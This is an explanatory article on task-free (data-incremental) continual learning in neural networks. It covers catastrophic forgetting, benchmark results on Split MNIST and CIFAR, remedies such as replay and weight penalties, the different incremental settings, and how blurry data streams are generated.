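# Data-incremental (task-free) continual learning: training on changing data streams without task boundaries

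## Background: training on a changing stream and forgetting

Data-incremental learning, also called task-free continual learning, trains a model on a stream of data whose composition changes over time. The model receives no information about which part of the stream a sample belongs to or when one part ends and the next begins. De Lange and Tuytelaars (2020) introduced the name "data-incremental learning" in *Continual Prototype Evolution*. Their examples come from self-driving cars, robots and video. When a car turns a corner or a robot enters another room, the incoming images change at once. They presented the setting as difficult, and also as practical because real streams rarely come with task labels. Both claims recur in the literature, and both need qualification.

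Data-incremental learning is a form of continual learning, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines as learning step by step from data whose distribution changes, adding new knowledge without overwriting the old. Neural networks are bad at this. When new data come in, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on everything they have, which takes a lot of computation. Training the existing network a little more on the new data alone would take less. This works when the distribution stays the same, as in ordinary training, but when the distribution changes, the new training overwrites earlier knowledge.

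### Learning from shuffled batches

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The network that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, used for handwritten digits takes in the 784 pixels of a small greyscale picture, passes them through two layers of 400 units and ends in ten outputs, one per digit. That comes to about 478,000 weights. Each output is a score zₖ, and a function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities:

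pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to one, so raising one digit's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The loss for a picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct digit. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

Training lowers the average loss over all n training pictures, L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together and ℓᵢ for the loss on picture i. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which this average rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a small step the opposite way. An exact gradient requires a pass over the entire dataset for every single step. Practitioners therefore estimate it from a mini-batch, a small group of b randomly drawn samples:

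θ ← θ − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), with the sum running over the batch

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of an image network that takes 450,000 steps to train on 1.28 million pictures. Using the full gradient at every step would take 5,000 times as much computation.

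The shortcut works because samples are drawn at random. Each of the n pictures is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected gradient of a sample is (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, which is ∇L. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* uses this as a one-line proof that the estimate is unbiased. Any particular batch will be somewhat off, but the errors average to zero and their variance falls as 1/b. The argument assumes that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every sample comes from the same distribution, whatever came before it. In practice, programs usually shuffle the dataset, go through it once without repeats and reshuffle for the next pass, because drawing with replacement would miss about 37% of the samples in each pass. This departs slightly from i.i.d. sampling, but each batch is still a random sample of the whole dataset.

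### The same pictures in order

Split MNIST is the standard toy problem for studying training without shuffling. MNIST contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, about 6,000 per digit, and 10,000 test images. Researchers split it into five tasks of two digits each, often 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trains on one task at a time. In the version most relevant here, it must then tell all ten digits apart.

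Let L₁ to L₅ be the average losses on the five pairs of digits. The pairs are about equally large, so the loss on the whole problem is roughly (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅)/5, and a shuffled batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. A batch of 0s and 1s estimates only ∇L₁. Once the 2s and 3s arrive, the batches estimate ∇L₂, and no term in the update keeps L₁ low any more. These batches give a biased estimate of the full gradient, and making them larger reduces the noise but not the bias. Because all the digits share the same weights, a step that lowers L₂ may raise L₁ by a lot.

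Van de Ven and colleagues observed this forgetting when they trained the network described above on each pair of digits in turn, for 2,000 steps per pair with 128 pictures per batch. They then tested it on all ten digits, and it got 19.89% right. Two digits make up about a fifth of the test pictures, so this is roughly the score of a network that recognises the latest pair and gets everything else wrong. When they trained the same network for the same total of 10,000 steps on batches drawn from all five pairs together, it got 98.17% right. A network of this size evidently has room for ten digits, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure.

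### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers had always expected new training to do some damage. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors speculated in 1986 that the damage might be mild, because the many small weight changes could largely cancel out in their effect on older knowledge.

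Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that forgetting in neural networks can be severe. As French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a network on the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of the old sums right. People also lose old associations when they learn new ones over them, but they do so gradually, which is why the networks' forgetting is called catastrophic. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in network models of how people recognise things they have studied.

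French attributed forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights. Those weights also let the network generalise from one example to another, which makes the problem hard to fix. Some early remedies reduced forgetting by making the internal patterns for different inputs overlap less, but this kind of sparse coding made networks worse at handling new examples. French also pointed out that a network that fails every old question can sometimes relearn the old material very quickly, so zero accuracy need not mean that every trace has gone. Later work found cases where more of the old learning was lost.

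Continual learning involves a trade-off between stability, which is preserving what a model has already learned, and plasticity, which is learning something new. *FIRE* (2026) gives the usual account of the conflict, in which strong stability can make a model too rigid to learn, while excessive plasticity makes it lose past knowledge. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two failures. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of two models that learn two tasks in turn. One scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new, the other does the reverse, and both average 50%.

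### Remedies, and whether they need to know where a task ends

Replay keeps some past samples, or trains a second model to generate imitations of them, and mixes these into later batches. This makes each batch more like one drawn from shuffled data. Mixing does not require task boundaries, but many experiments use them to decide when to fill the buffer of stored samples. Van de Ven and colleagues added samples to their buffer only after each task ended. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) does the same, adding up to 50 samples for each new class. Other methods fill the buffer sample by sample, without task boundaries.

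Weight penalties discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. For each past task, the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds the term (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)² to the loss. Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, aᵢ is its value when that task ended, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the weight mattered for that task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The standard form needs task boundaries because it records aᵢ and computes Fᵢ when each task ends.

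Distillation constrains the network's outputs but lets its individual weights change. In Learning without Forgetting, a frozen copy of the older network processes the new images, and the current network is trained to keep its output probabilities close to the copy's. The standard method also needs a task boundary, because the copy is made at the end of the previous task.

The remaining approach gives each task its own part of the network, such as a separate output layer or subset of units. In the extreme case, each task has its own network and no forgetting occurs. This approach also requires the most information, because the learner must be given each sample's task or infer it, in both training and testing.

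### Three reference points

A score of 60% on a changing stream is hard to interpret without knowing what the same network would score under easier conditions, so researchers report baselines alongside their methods. Plain sequential training uses the stream in its original order, with nothing to prevent forgetting, and usually gives the lowest score. Joint training has all the data available from the start, shuffled, for as many passes as needed, and its score is the usual target. An intermediate baseline makes a single pass over the same samples in shuffled order, which keeps the one-pass limit but removes the effect of order.

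De Lange and Tuytelaars ran all of these on Split MNIST and on two harder problems built from small colour photographs, Split CIFAR-10 (ten classes in five tasks) and Split CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes in twenty tasks). New samples arrived ten at a time. The table gives the final accuracy on all classes, in per cent.

| Training | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
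| Joint, several shuffled passes | 98.44 | 83.02 | 50.28 |
| One shuffled pass | 96.57 | 62.31 | 20.10 |
| Plain sequential, one pass | 19.75 | 18.55 | 3.53 |

The middle row separates the effect of training in a single pass from the effect of data order. On Split MNIST, restricting the network to one pass lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and putting the data in order lowers it by another 77. On Split CIFAR-100, the single pass lowers accuracy by 30 points and the order by 17, so most of the shortfall comes from seeing each picture once. Comparing only the top and bottom rows there would wrongly attribute that shortfall to the changing stream. Any claim that data-incremental learning is harder has to distinguish these two effects.

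A method trained on an ordered stream can still outperform the single shuffled pass. De Lange and Tuytelaars' own method did so slightly, reaching 21.62% on the ordered CIFAR-100 stream, probably in good part because its memory of 5,000 past samples let it train on some pictures repeatedly.

On an easy benchmark like Split MNIST, replay can recover most of the accuracy lost by training on the data in sequence. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) tested several replay methods with a single pass through Split MNIST and a buffer size of 1,000. Their average accuracies ranged from 83.0% to 91.8%. The method that averaged 83.0% varied by about 15 points across six runs, while the best method varied by 0.3, so a good average may hide some very bad runs.

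A network that forgot nothing and stayed perfectly able to learn may still fall short of joint training. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested this by splitting image datasets at random into four chunks and training a network on them in sequence. (They also call this setup data-incremental, but all four chunks have the same distribution, so the stream does not change in the sense used here.) They saved a copy of the network after each chunk, so that nothing it had learned could be lost, then trained a simple classifier on the combined internal features of all four copies. This combination beat plain sequential training but consistently did worse than a network trained at each stage on all the data so far.

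Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to what they call co-observation, meaning that some useful features emerge only when a network trains on different parts of the data together. In a small demonstration with MNIST, one task was to tell odd from even digits in clean pictures, and the other was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy pictures. The test was to tell odd from even digits in noisy pictures. Networks trained on both tasks together did better on this test than the combined copies of a network trained on the tasks one after the other.

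The finding also helps distinguish distillation from replay, which otherwise look alike. In the four-chunk experiments, distillation roughly matched the combined copies, which suggests that it prevented forgetting but did little else. Replay did worse than the copies when it stored about 3% of past data, matched them at about 15%, and closed half of the remaining gap to joint training at about 30%. Hess and colleagues do not claim that missing co-observation generally does as much damage as forgetting. But a learner that is allowed to keep few or no old samples could still fall short of the joint-training score even if it stops forgetting.

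## What the learner is told: four incremental settings

Plain sequential training scored 19.89% on Split MNIST when the network had to choose among all ten digits. With the same pictures in the same order, it scores much higher when the network is given more information at test time. In their 2022 paper, van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings by what the learner has to work out at test time. They describe each sample by an input x ∈ X, a task identifier c ∈ C and a within-task label y ∈ Y.

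In task-incremental learning, the function to learn is f: X × C → Y. On Split MNIST, the learner is told which pair of digits an image comes from. If it is the second pair, the learner only has to decide between 2 and 3, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Learning several musical instruments is similar, because a player normally knows which instrument they are playing.

In domain-incremental learning, the function is f: X → Y. Every task has the same possible outputs, and the learner isn't given the task identifier. If the digit pairs are in numerical order, the learner has to decide whether a digit is even or odd. Guessing still scores 50%, and the learner doesn't need to know which pair the picture came from. Learning to drive in different weather is an everyday example.

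In class-incremental learning, the function is f: X → C × Y. The learner has to supply both the task and the label within it, which together pick out one of the ten digits, so guessing scores 10%. The problem therefore has two parts:

p(digit | picture) = p(pair | picture) × p(digit | picture, pair)

A network that was 99% accurate within each pair but identified the right pair only 60% of the time would get roughly 59% of the digits right. Telling apart classes from different tasks is usually the hard part. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, gives the example of a learner that first trains on 1s and 2s and later on 7s and 8s. It must then tell a handwritten 1 from a 7 without having trained on the two together, which a task-incremental learner never has to do.

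Older papers named these versions after the network's output layer. According to *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018), Split MNIST began as a "multi-headed" problem with five output layers, one per pair of digits, and the identifier determined which one to use. Other researchers then proposed "single-headed" versions, one with ten outputs and another with two, and the results were hard to compare. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) prefers to classify problems by the information available at test time, because a network can also use the identifier in its hidden layers.

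### How much the setting matters

In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues tested twelve methods, each in every setting where it could be used. For Split MNIST, they used the network and training schedule described earlier and averaged 20 runs. They paired the digits at random in each run, so in the domain-incremental setting the learner had to decide whether a digit was the first or second of its pair. For Split CIFAR-100, they used ten tasks of ten classes, trained for 5,000 steps of 256 pictures per task, and averaged ten runs. They used convolutional layers, which extract visual features, already trained on CIFAR-10 and kept them frozen.

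All the methods had access to the identifier during training, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of having it at test time. The table gives final accuracy (%) for the baselines, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and replay with 100 stored images per class.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
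| Plain sequential | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | – | 76.83 | – | – |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

The joint-training row shows how hard each setting is when the learner trains on all the data together. On Split MNIST, joint-training accuracy barely changes across settings, so nearly all of the decline in the plain sequential row comes from training in order. On Split CIFAR-100, joint training loses 29 points between the task- and class-incremental columns because the choice grows from ten classes to a hundred. Forgetting therefore doesn't account for all of the 54 points that plain sequential training loses.

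The domain-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100 is also rather artificial. Joint training does slightly worse on it than on the hundred-way problem, probably because each of its ten outputs must cover ten unrelated classes. Van de Ven and colleagues themselves call datasets split by class less intuitive or realistic for this setting.

Separate networks for each task are a strong baseline for task-incremental learning. They split the same total number of weights among the tasks and forget nothing, and neither EWC nor replay beats them on either benchmark. To do better, a method has to use what it learns in one task to help with another.

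EWC comes close to joint training in the task-incremental columns but barely improves on plain training in the class-incremental ones. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a weight penalty can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the network learns to separate 2 from 3, but the network isn't trained to tell a 1 from a 2 in either step. Replay allows that comparison by putting old and new digits in the same batch.

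### What later comparisons found

The contrast has held up, but the evidence that weight penalties help has weakened. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network on Split MNIST with EWC and got 97.2% in the task-incremental setting and 19.8% in the class-incremental one. Their plain sequential baseline reached 98.1% in the former, compared with 84.32% in 2022. EWC's large advantage in the 2022 task-incremental results evidently depended on how the baseline was trained.

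De Haan and colleagues argue that better estimates of which weights matter would not make methods like EWC work. Training on a new class lowers the outputs for old classes by an amount that varies from sample to sample. A weight penalty adds the same correction for every sample, so it can counteract this effect only on average. In a small network with two tasks, even a penalty using the full importance matrix, including interactions between weights, failed to solve the class-incremental problem. Their own method, which builds the protection into the network's activity, reached 51.4% on the full Split MNIST problem without replay, compared with 71.1% for replay with 200 stored samples.

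Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found a different fault, which is that EWC assigns very little importance to weights that the network relies on for its most confident correct answers. EWC estimates importance from squared gradients after training on a task. For weights feeding output k, these are proportional to (pₖ − yₖ)², where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the factor for that class is 0.25, but at 0.99 it is only 0.0001.

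Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of the output scores when computing importance, leaving the rest of EWC unchanged. On CIFAR-100 split into five equal tasks, this raised final class-incremental accuracy from 17.80% to 46.89%, and with twenty tasks from 5.48% to 18.00%. A network that recognised only the latest task could score at most 20% and 5% respectively, so the original EWC's accuracy was about what near-total forgetting would produce, while the corrected version clearly retained something from earlier tasks.

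This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of de Haan and colleagues' argument, that weight penalties are useless in this setting. But a penalty that cannot cancel the interference on every sample may still reduce it substantially. Neither result removes the need for task boundaries. Liu and Chang compute importance at the end of each task, and de Haan and colleagues leave training without explicit boundaries to future work.

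### The learner and the evaluator

The three settings specify what is available at test time, but not necessarily during training. De Lange and Tuytelaars describe both by dividing a continual learning system into a learner, which updates the model, and an evaluator, which can test the model independently at any time.

The learner receives samples from a stream S. At any moment it can freely revisit one part of the stream, called the horizon D. For each update it takes a small batch B from D. It may also have a limited memory for stored samples or copies of the model. In ordinary offline training, D is the whole stream. When D = B, the learner must move on after each batch, keeping only what fits in its memory.

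The identifier t tells the learner which horizon a sample belongs to. (It plays the same role as c above.) For task-incremental learning, the horizon is

Dₜ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ, tᵢ) ∈ S : tᵢ = t}

On Split MNIST, D₂ would be the roughly 12,000 training images of 2s and 3s, which the learner can shuffle and revisit. When t changes to 3, this signals to the learner that the next pair of digits has arrived. Class-incremental learning defines the horizon by a subset of classes, and domain-incremental learning defines it by a domain. In both, the learner gets t during training, but the evaluator does not.

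In data-incremental learning, neither agent ever receives the task identifier t. The horizon can be any part of the stream, from a single batch to anything less than the whole stream. If Split MNIST arrives ten pictures at a time, the learner sees about 1,200 batches of 2s and 3s, with nothing to mark the first or last batch. It can process each batch as it arrives or try to infer its own identifier from the stream's statistics. De Lange and Tuytelaars compare the settings as follows.

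| Setting | Learner receives | Evaluator receives | Horizon | i.i.d. stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | x, y | x, y | one batch | yes |
| Task-incremental | x, y, t | x, y, t | one task | no |
| Class-incremental | x, y, t | x, y | one subset of classes | no |
| Domain-incremental | x, y, t | x, y | one domain | no |
| Data-incremental | x, y | x, y | any part of the stream | no |

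They also argue that supplying t may require arbitrary decisions about where one task stops and another starts.

Later work supports this. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, point out that no scale for dividing behaviour into tasks is privileged, since a task could reasonably be locomotion, running or extending a leg. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, on a forecasting dataset, changing only the division into time periods substantially changed the errors and forgetting scores of every method tested. Letting the learner find its own boundaries doesn't entirely avoid the problem because, as Korte and colleagues note, the experimenter still has to choose a criterion for what counts as a change, and different criteria produce different boundaries.

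### A fourth setting or a separate distinction?

De Lange and Tuytelaars present data-incremental learning as a fourth paradigm, more general than the other three. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues instead call the distinction between task-based and task-free learning "orthogonal" to the three settings, meaning that each setting can be either task-based or task-free.

In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias wrote that their settings "no longer apply" if training has no clear task boundaries. They reversed this position in the 2022 paper, written with Tuytelaars, which separates the underlying tasks from the order and proportions in which they appear in the stream. For example, if 0s and 1s gradually give way to 2s and 3s, the learner can still be tested on which of the ten digits a picture shows, or only on whether the digit is even, so the distinction between class- and domain-incremental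 learning still applies.

Part of the disagreement arises because "task-free" has two meanings. The 2024 chapter uses it for streams in which transitions are gradual or tasks return. De Lange and Tuytelaars use it to describe what the learner is told. Split MNIST, presented in five sharply separated blocks with the task identifier hidden, is data-incremental by their definition but task-based by the chapter's. A gradually changing stream with a task identifier attached to every sample would be task-free by the chapter's definition but not data-incremental by theirs.

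De Lange and Tuytelaars's definition is more useful for working out how much the missing information affects performance, because it can apply to an otherwise unchanged stream. But van de Ven and colleagues are right that it doesn't specify what the learner must predict at test time. A data-incremental learner may face a class-incremental or domain-incremental test, but not a task-incremental one, which would require disclosing t. The data-incremental results on Split MNIST given earlier use the class-incremental test, with ten possible answers.

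### Task-free, task-agnostic, online and streaming

"Task-agnostic" is even less precise. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues lists four uses of the term: the learner may not be given the task identifier during testing, may not be given it during training, may not be told when tasks switch, or may face a stream with no discrete tasks. De Lange and Tuytelaars treat both "task-free" and "task-agnostic" as synonyms for data-incremental learning.

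A learner can also get a boundary signal without the identifier. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, treat these as two kinds of privileged information. A system can use the identifier to decide how to behave now, and a boundary signal to decide when to consolidate what it has learned. If 0s and 1s return after a long absence, the learner can tell from a boundary signal that something has changed, but not that an old task is back. "Boundary-free" is best kept for learners that get no such signal, though they may still look for changes themselves.

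"Online" usually means that the learner sees each sample once, and "streaming" means that samples arrive one at a time. In either case, the learner may or may not get an identifier. Classical online learning also assumes an i.i.d. stream, which continual learning does not. Recent papers often combine several conditions under one name. *LargeMonitor* (2026), for example, defines online task-free continual learning as seeing each sample exactly once, with no identifiers in training or testing and no notice of when the distribution shifts.

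Meinert and colleagues make a similar separation for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. They want agents to be task-free, online and non-episodic, meaning that the environment never resets to a starting state. None of these properties implies the others. They cite 3RL, in which the agent chooses actions without a task identifier and learns online, but the environment still resets after each episode. 3RL also keeps separate replay buffers for the current task and older ones, so it needs task information for training but not for choosing actions. An experiment with another method, PT-DQN, met all three conditions. It was one uninterrupted run in which the rewards changed on a schedule hidden from the agent.

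### Does withholding the identifier make learning harder?

Suppose two learners face the same stream and the same test, with the same horizon, memory and computing budget, but only one of them receives t. That learner can do anything the other can by ignoring t, so its best achievable accuracy is at least as high. In this sense, data-incremental learning is never easier than the same problem with identifiers.

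The argument applies to both the task- and class-incremental versions of Split MNIST, even though they seem to be different problems. Once the learner knows the pair of digits, choosing the first or second is the same as naming the digit, so both versions have the same correct answers.

Giving a method the task identifier t does not guarantee that the method will use it well. van de Ven and Tolias in effect tested this with Permuted MNIST, where each of ten tasks contains all the digits, with their pixels scrambled in a fixed way that differs from task to task. In both the task- and domain-incremental versions, the learner must identify the digit, and the only difference is whether it gets t. Learning without Forgetting scored higher without the identifier (72.64%) than with it (69.84%), as did replay with generated pictures (95.09% without, 92.52% with).

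These methods would have scored higher without the task identifier t. They used it only to select an output layer, but the pixel scrambling would matter most in the layers closer to the input. When van de Ven and Tolias also used t to switch hidden units on and off, every method's task-incremental score improved.

The argument also allows the two best scores to be equal. How much t helps depends on when it is missing. In the 2022 comparison, withholding t at test time lowered the Split MNIST score by about 10 points for replay and about 78 for EWC.

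Withholding t during training is a separate change, and it does not affect some methods. Plain sequential training with ten shared outputs never uses t, so disclosing it during training would not change the weights or the 19.89% score. Korte and colleagues state more generally that moving the task divisions should not change accuracy if the update rule does not use them. Methods that rely on task boundaries, such as standard EWC, need a substitute when t is withheld.

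Labels can reveal a task change even when the learner receives no task identifier. If a learner has seen only 0s and 1s for a thousand batches, a batch labeled 2 and 3 signals the change. van de Ven and colleagues note that class-incremental training often supplies the task identity implicitly in this way, while domain-incremental studies should state whether they provide it. In the even-or-odd version, the labels stay the same throughout, so any clue has to come from the images.

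Many comparisons change the stream or the learner's access to it as well as what the learner is told. Van de Ven and Tolias suggested that learning without clear boundaries is "potentially a lot harder", partly because the learner can no longer draw random batches from a task or pass over its data several times. Those limits depend on the horizon, which can be set separately from whether the learner receives t. A data-incremental learner could shuffle and reuse a horizon of 5,000 samples without ever receiving t, and a task-incremental learner could be limited to one pass. The shuffled-stream control on Split CIFAR-100 showed that a single pass alone reduced performance by 30 points.

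*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty of the task-free setting to the lack of explicit boundaries. But its experiments use a stream in which tasks shift gradually and some classes appear in more than one task, so a lower score than on a standard benchmark could have several causes. Gradual change might even help. If the transitions on Split MNIST were so wide that every batch contained all ten digits in equal proportions, the stream would be the same as the shuffled one, on which a single pass gave 96.57% instead of 19.75%.

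## How streams without clear boundaries are generated

Most task-free streams start out as an ordinary fixed dataset. The experimenter divides it into parts, usually by class, and decides how likely each part is to supply the next sample at every point in the stream. These parts are still tasks, but the learner never hears of them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, write the distribution at step t as a mixture:

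Pₜ = Σₖ αₖ(t) Pₖ

Here Pₖ is the distribution of samples within task k, and αₖ(t) is that task's share of the stream at step t, with the shares adding up to one. The functions αₖ(t) together form the schedule, and most of the generators below differ mainly in their schedules. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *StrLoRA* for models that handle both images and text. They point out that the usual one-task-at-a-time stream is a special case in which one share is 1 and the others are 0.

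### Three classes on four schedules

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses, and the stream has 300 batches. The cats are centred on batch 50, the dogs on batch 150 and the horses on batch 250. With hard switches, the first 100 batches contain only cats, the next 100 only dogs and the rest only horses. With linear blending, a class's share falls steadily from 100% at its own centre to zero at the next one. A Gaussian schedule gives each class a bell curve around its centre μₖ and rescales the curves so that they add up to one:

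αₖ(t) = exp(−(t − μₖ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(t − μⱼ)²/2σ²)

The width σ sets how much the classes overlap. The table gives the percentages of cats, dogs and horses. Some totals are 101 because of rounding.

| Batch | Hard switches | Linear | Gaussian, σ = 20 | Gaussian, σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 |
| 90 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
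| 125 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 25 / 75 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 26 / 71 / 4 |
| 150 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 11 / 79 / 11 |
| 250 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 12 / 88 |

The narrow Gaussian produces an almost abrupt switch. With the wide one, the stream never contains only dogs, and some horses appear long before their own part of the stream.

The effect of σ also depends on how far apart the centres are. If Δ is the distance between two neighbouring centres and m is their midpoint, the ratio of the later class to the earlier one is exp(Δ(t − m)/σ²). If we ignore the horses, the dogs' share takes about 4.4σ²/Δ batches to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 18 batches when σ is 20 and 110 when σ is 50.

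The same σ can therefore produce very different amounts of overlap on different datasets. Sun and colleagues measure overlap as the fraction of steps at which no task's share reaches a chosen threshold. With σ = 20, this fraction was 0.92 on CoraFull, a network of scientific papers with about 570 per task, but 0.11 on RomanEmpire, which has about 2,500 items per task.

The experimenter also has to convert the shares into whole numbers of samples. At batch 125 on the wide Gaussian schedule, a batch of ten should contain 2.6 cats, 7.1 dogs and 0.4 horses. Sun and colleagues round each number down and fill any remaining places in order of the largest remainder, which produces three cats, seven dogs and no horses. A batch of twenty would include one horse. If the experimenter instead drew each sample at random according to the shares, about 30% of the batches of ten would contain a horse.

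Sun and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on Arxiv-CL, a citation network of computer science papers. Going from 10 to 20 samples per batch raised the average accuracy of plain sequential training over the stream from 18.5% to 25.2%. They attribute such gains to the finer rounding. But they kept σ at 60 batches, while doubling the batch size halved the number of batches between centres. Each transition therefore covered about four times as many samples, and this greater overlap may explain much of the gain.

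### i-Blurry and Si-Blurry

The simplest way to blur a stream is to move some samples into other tasks. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) did this with CIFAR-10, keeping 90% of each task's data and swapping the remaining 10% with other tasks. *Dual-CBA* (2024) uses Blurry-K, in which K% of a task's training data can appear in other tasks, with K set to 10 and 30.

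Hyunseo Koh and co-authors introduced a more elaborate generator, i-Blurry, in *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021). It has two parameters, N and M. N is the percentage of classes that are disjoint, which means each appears in only one task. The rest are blurry classes, which have a main task but also appear in the others, and M controls how many of their samples appear in those other tasks. The usual values are N = 50 and M = 10. A higher N means less blurring, and N = 100 gives the standard stream with none.

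*Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) uses these values to divide CIFAR-100 into ten tasks. Each task gets five disjoint classes and is the main task of five blurry ones. A blurry class contributes M samples to every other task. If M is a count per class, each blurry class has 410 of its 500 training images in its main task and 10 in each of the other nine. A task of 5,000 images then contains 450 images (9%) from the 45 blurry classes that have a different main task, or about one image in 500 from each of those classes.

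In i-Blurry every task has the same number of new classes. Moon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary*, considered this unrealistic and made the allocation random. They called the new version Si-Blurry, for "stochastic incremental blurry". *GACL* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the classes at random into disjoint and blurry ones. The disjoint class ratio sets the size of each group.
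2. Assign the classes in each group to tasks at random, so that the number of classes varies from task to task.
3. Take a random portion of the samples from the blurry part of each task and move them to the blurry parts of other tasks. The blurry sample ratio sets the size of this portion.
4. Combine the disjoint and blurry parts of each task.

Moon and colleagues set the disjoint class ratio to 50% and the blurry sample ratio to 10%. With these standard settings, half of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images belong to blurry classes, and the generator moves 10% of those, or 2,500. The other 95% of the images stay in the task to which their class was assigned. But Si-Blurry is still a common test of task-free learning, and *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* used a five-task version in 2026.

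Moon and colleagues plotted their stream beside a year of search trends from the Korean search engine Naver to support their claim that the stream is realistic. Both are irregular, but search volumes are not labelled training data, and a visual resemblance doesn't show that the stream's proportions or timing are right.

### DRIFT

DRIFT (Sun et al., May 2026) applies the mixture formula to graphs, which are sets of items joined by links. The learner classifies items such as papers in a citation network or posts on Reddit, and new items arrive ten at a time. Each task has two classes, giving 9 to 35 tasks per dataset. The benchmark has three kinds of stream besides hard switches.

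Its main streams use the Gaussian schedule, with each task centred on the middle of the period it would occupy in a hard-switch stream. They set σ to 20 on CoraFull, 40 on RomanEmpire, 60 on Arxiv-CL and 120 on Reddit-CL. Sun and colleagues describe all four as high-overlap settings, although their own overlap measure is only 0.31 on RomanEmpire.

Boundary-local mixing changes the stream only around each task switch. The generator pools the last five batches of one task with the first five of the next and spreads the samples evenly over those ten batches. The earlier task's share of each batch therefore falls from 100% to about 50% and then to zero, so the stream has two smaller jumps instead of one large one.

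Global mixing takes a fraction p of each task's samples and scatters them over the whole stream, so every task is present in small amounts throughout. The remaining samples stay in hard-switch order. Sun and colleagues use p = 10% and p = 30%.

Che and colleagues' stream for image-and-text models has no clear transitions. For each chunk, they randomly choose 1 to 11 datasets and draw 2,000 samples from them in varying proportions. Other generators focus on different features of the stream. The NICv2 protocol divides CORe50's videos of objects into many small batches, and *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023) generates streams in which classes reappear. Some benchmarks need no generator because they keep samples in the order of their real timestamps.

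### Hidden and absent boundaries

A stream can still have boundaries when the task identifier is withheld. If each task's share of the data jumps from one value to another, the boundary is hidden, but the learner may be able to detect it, for instance from a sudden rise in its loss. If the shares change so gradually that no step stands out, there is no boundary to detect.

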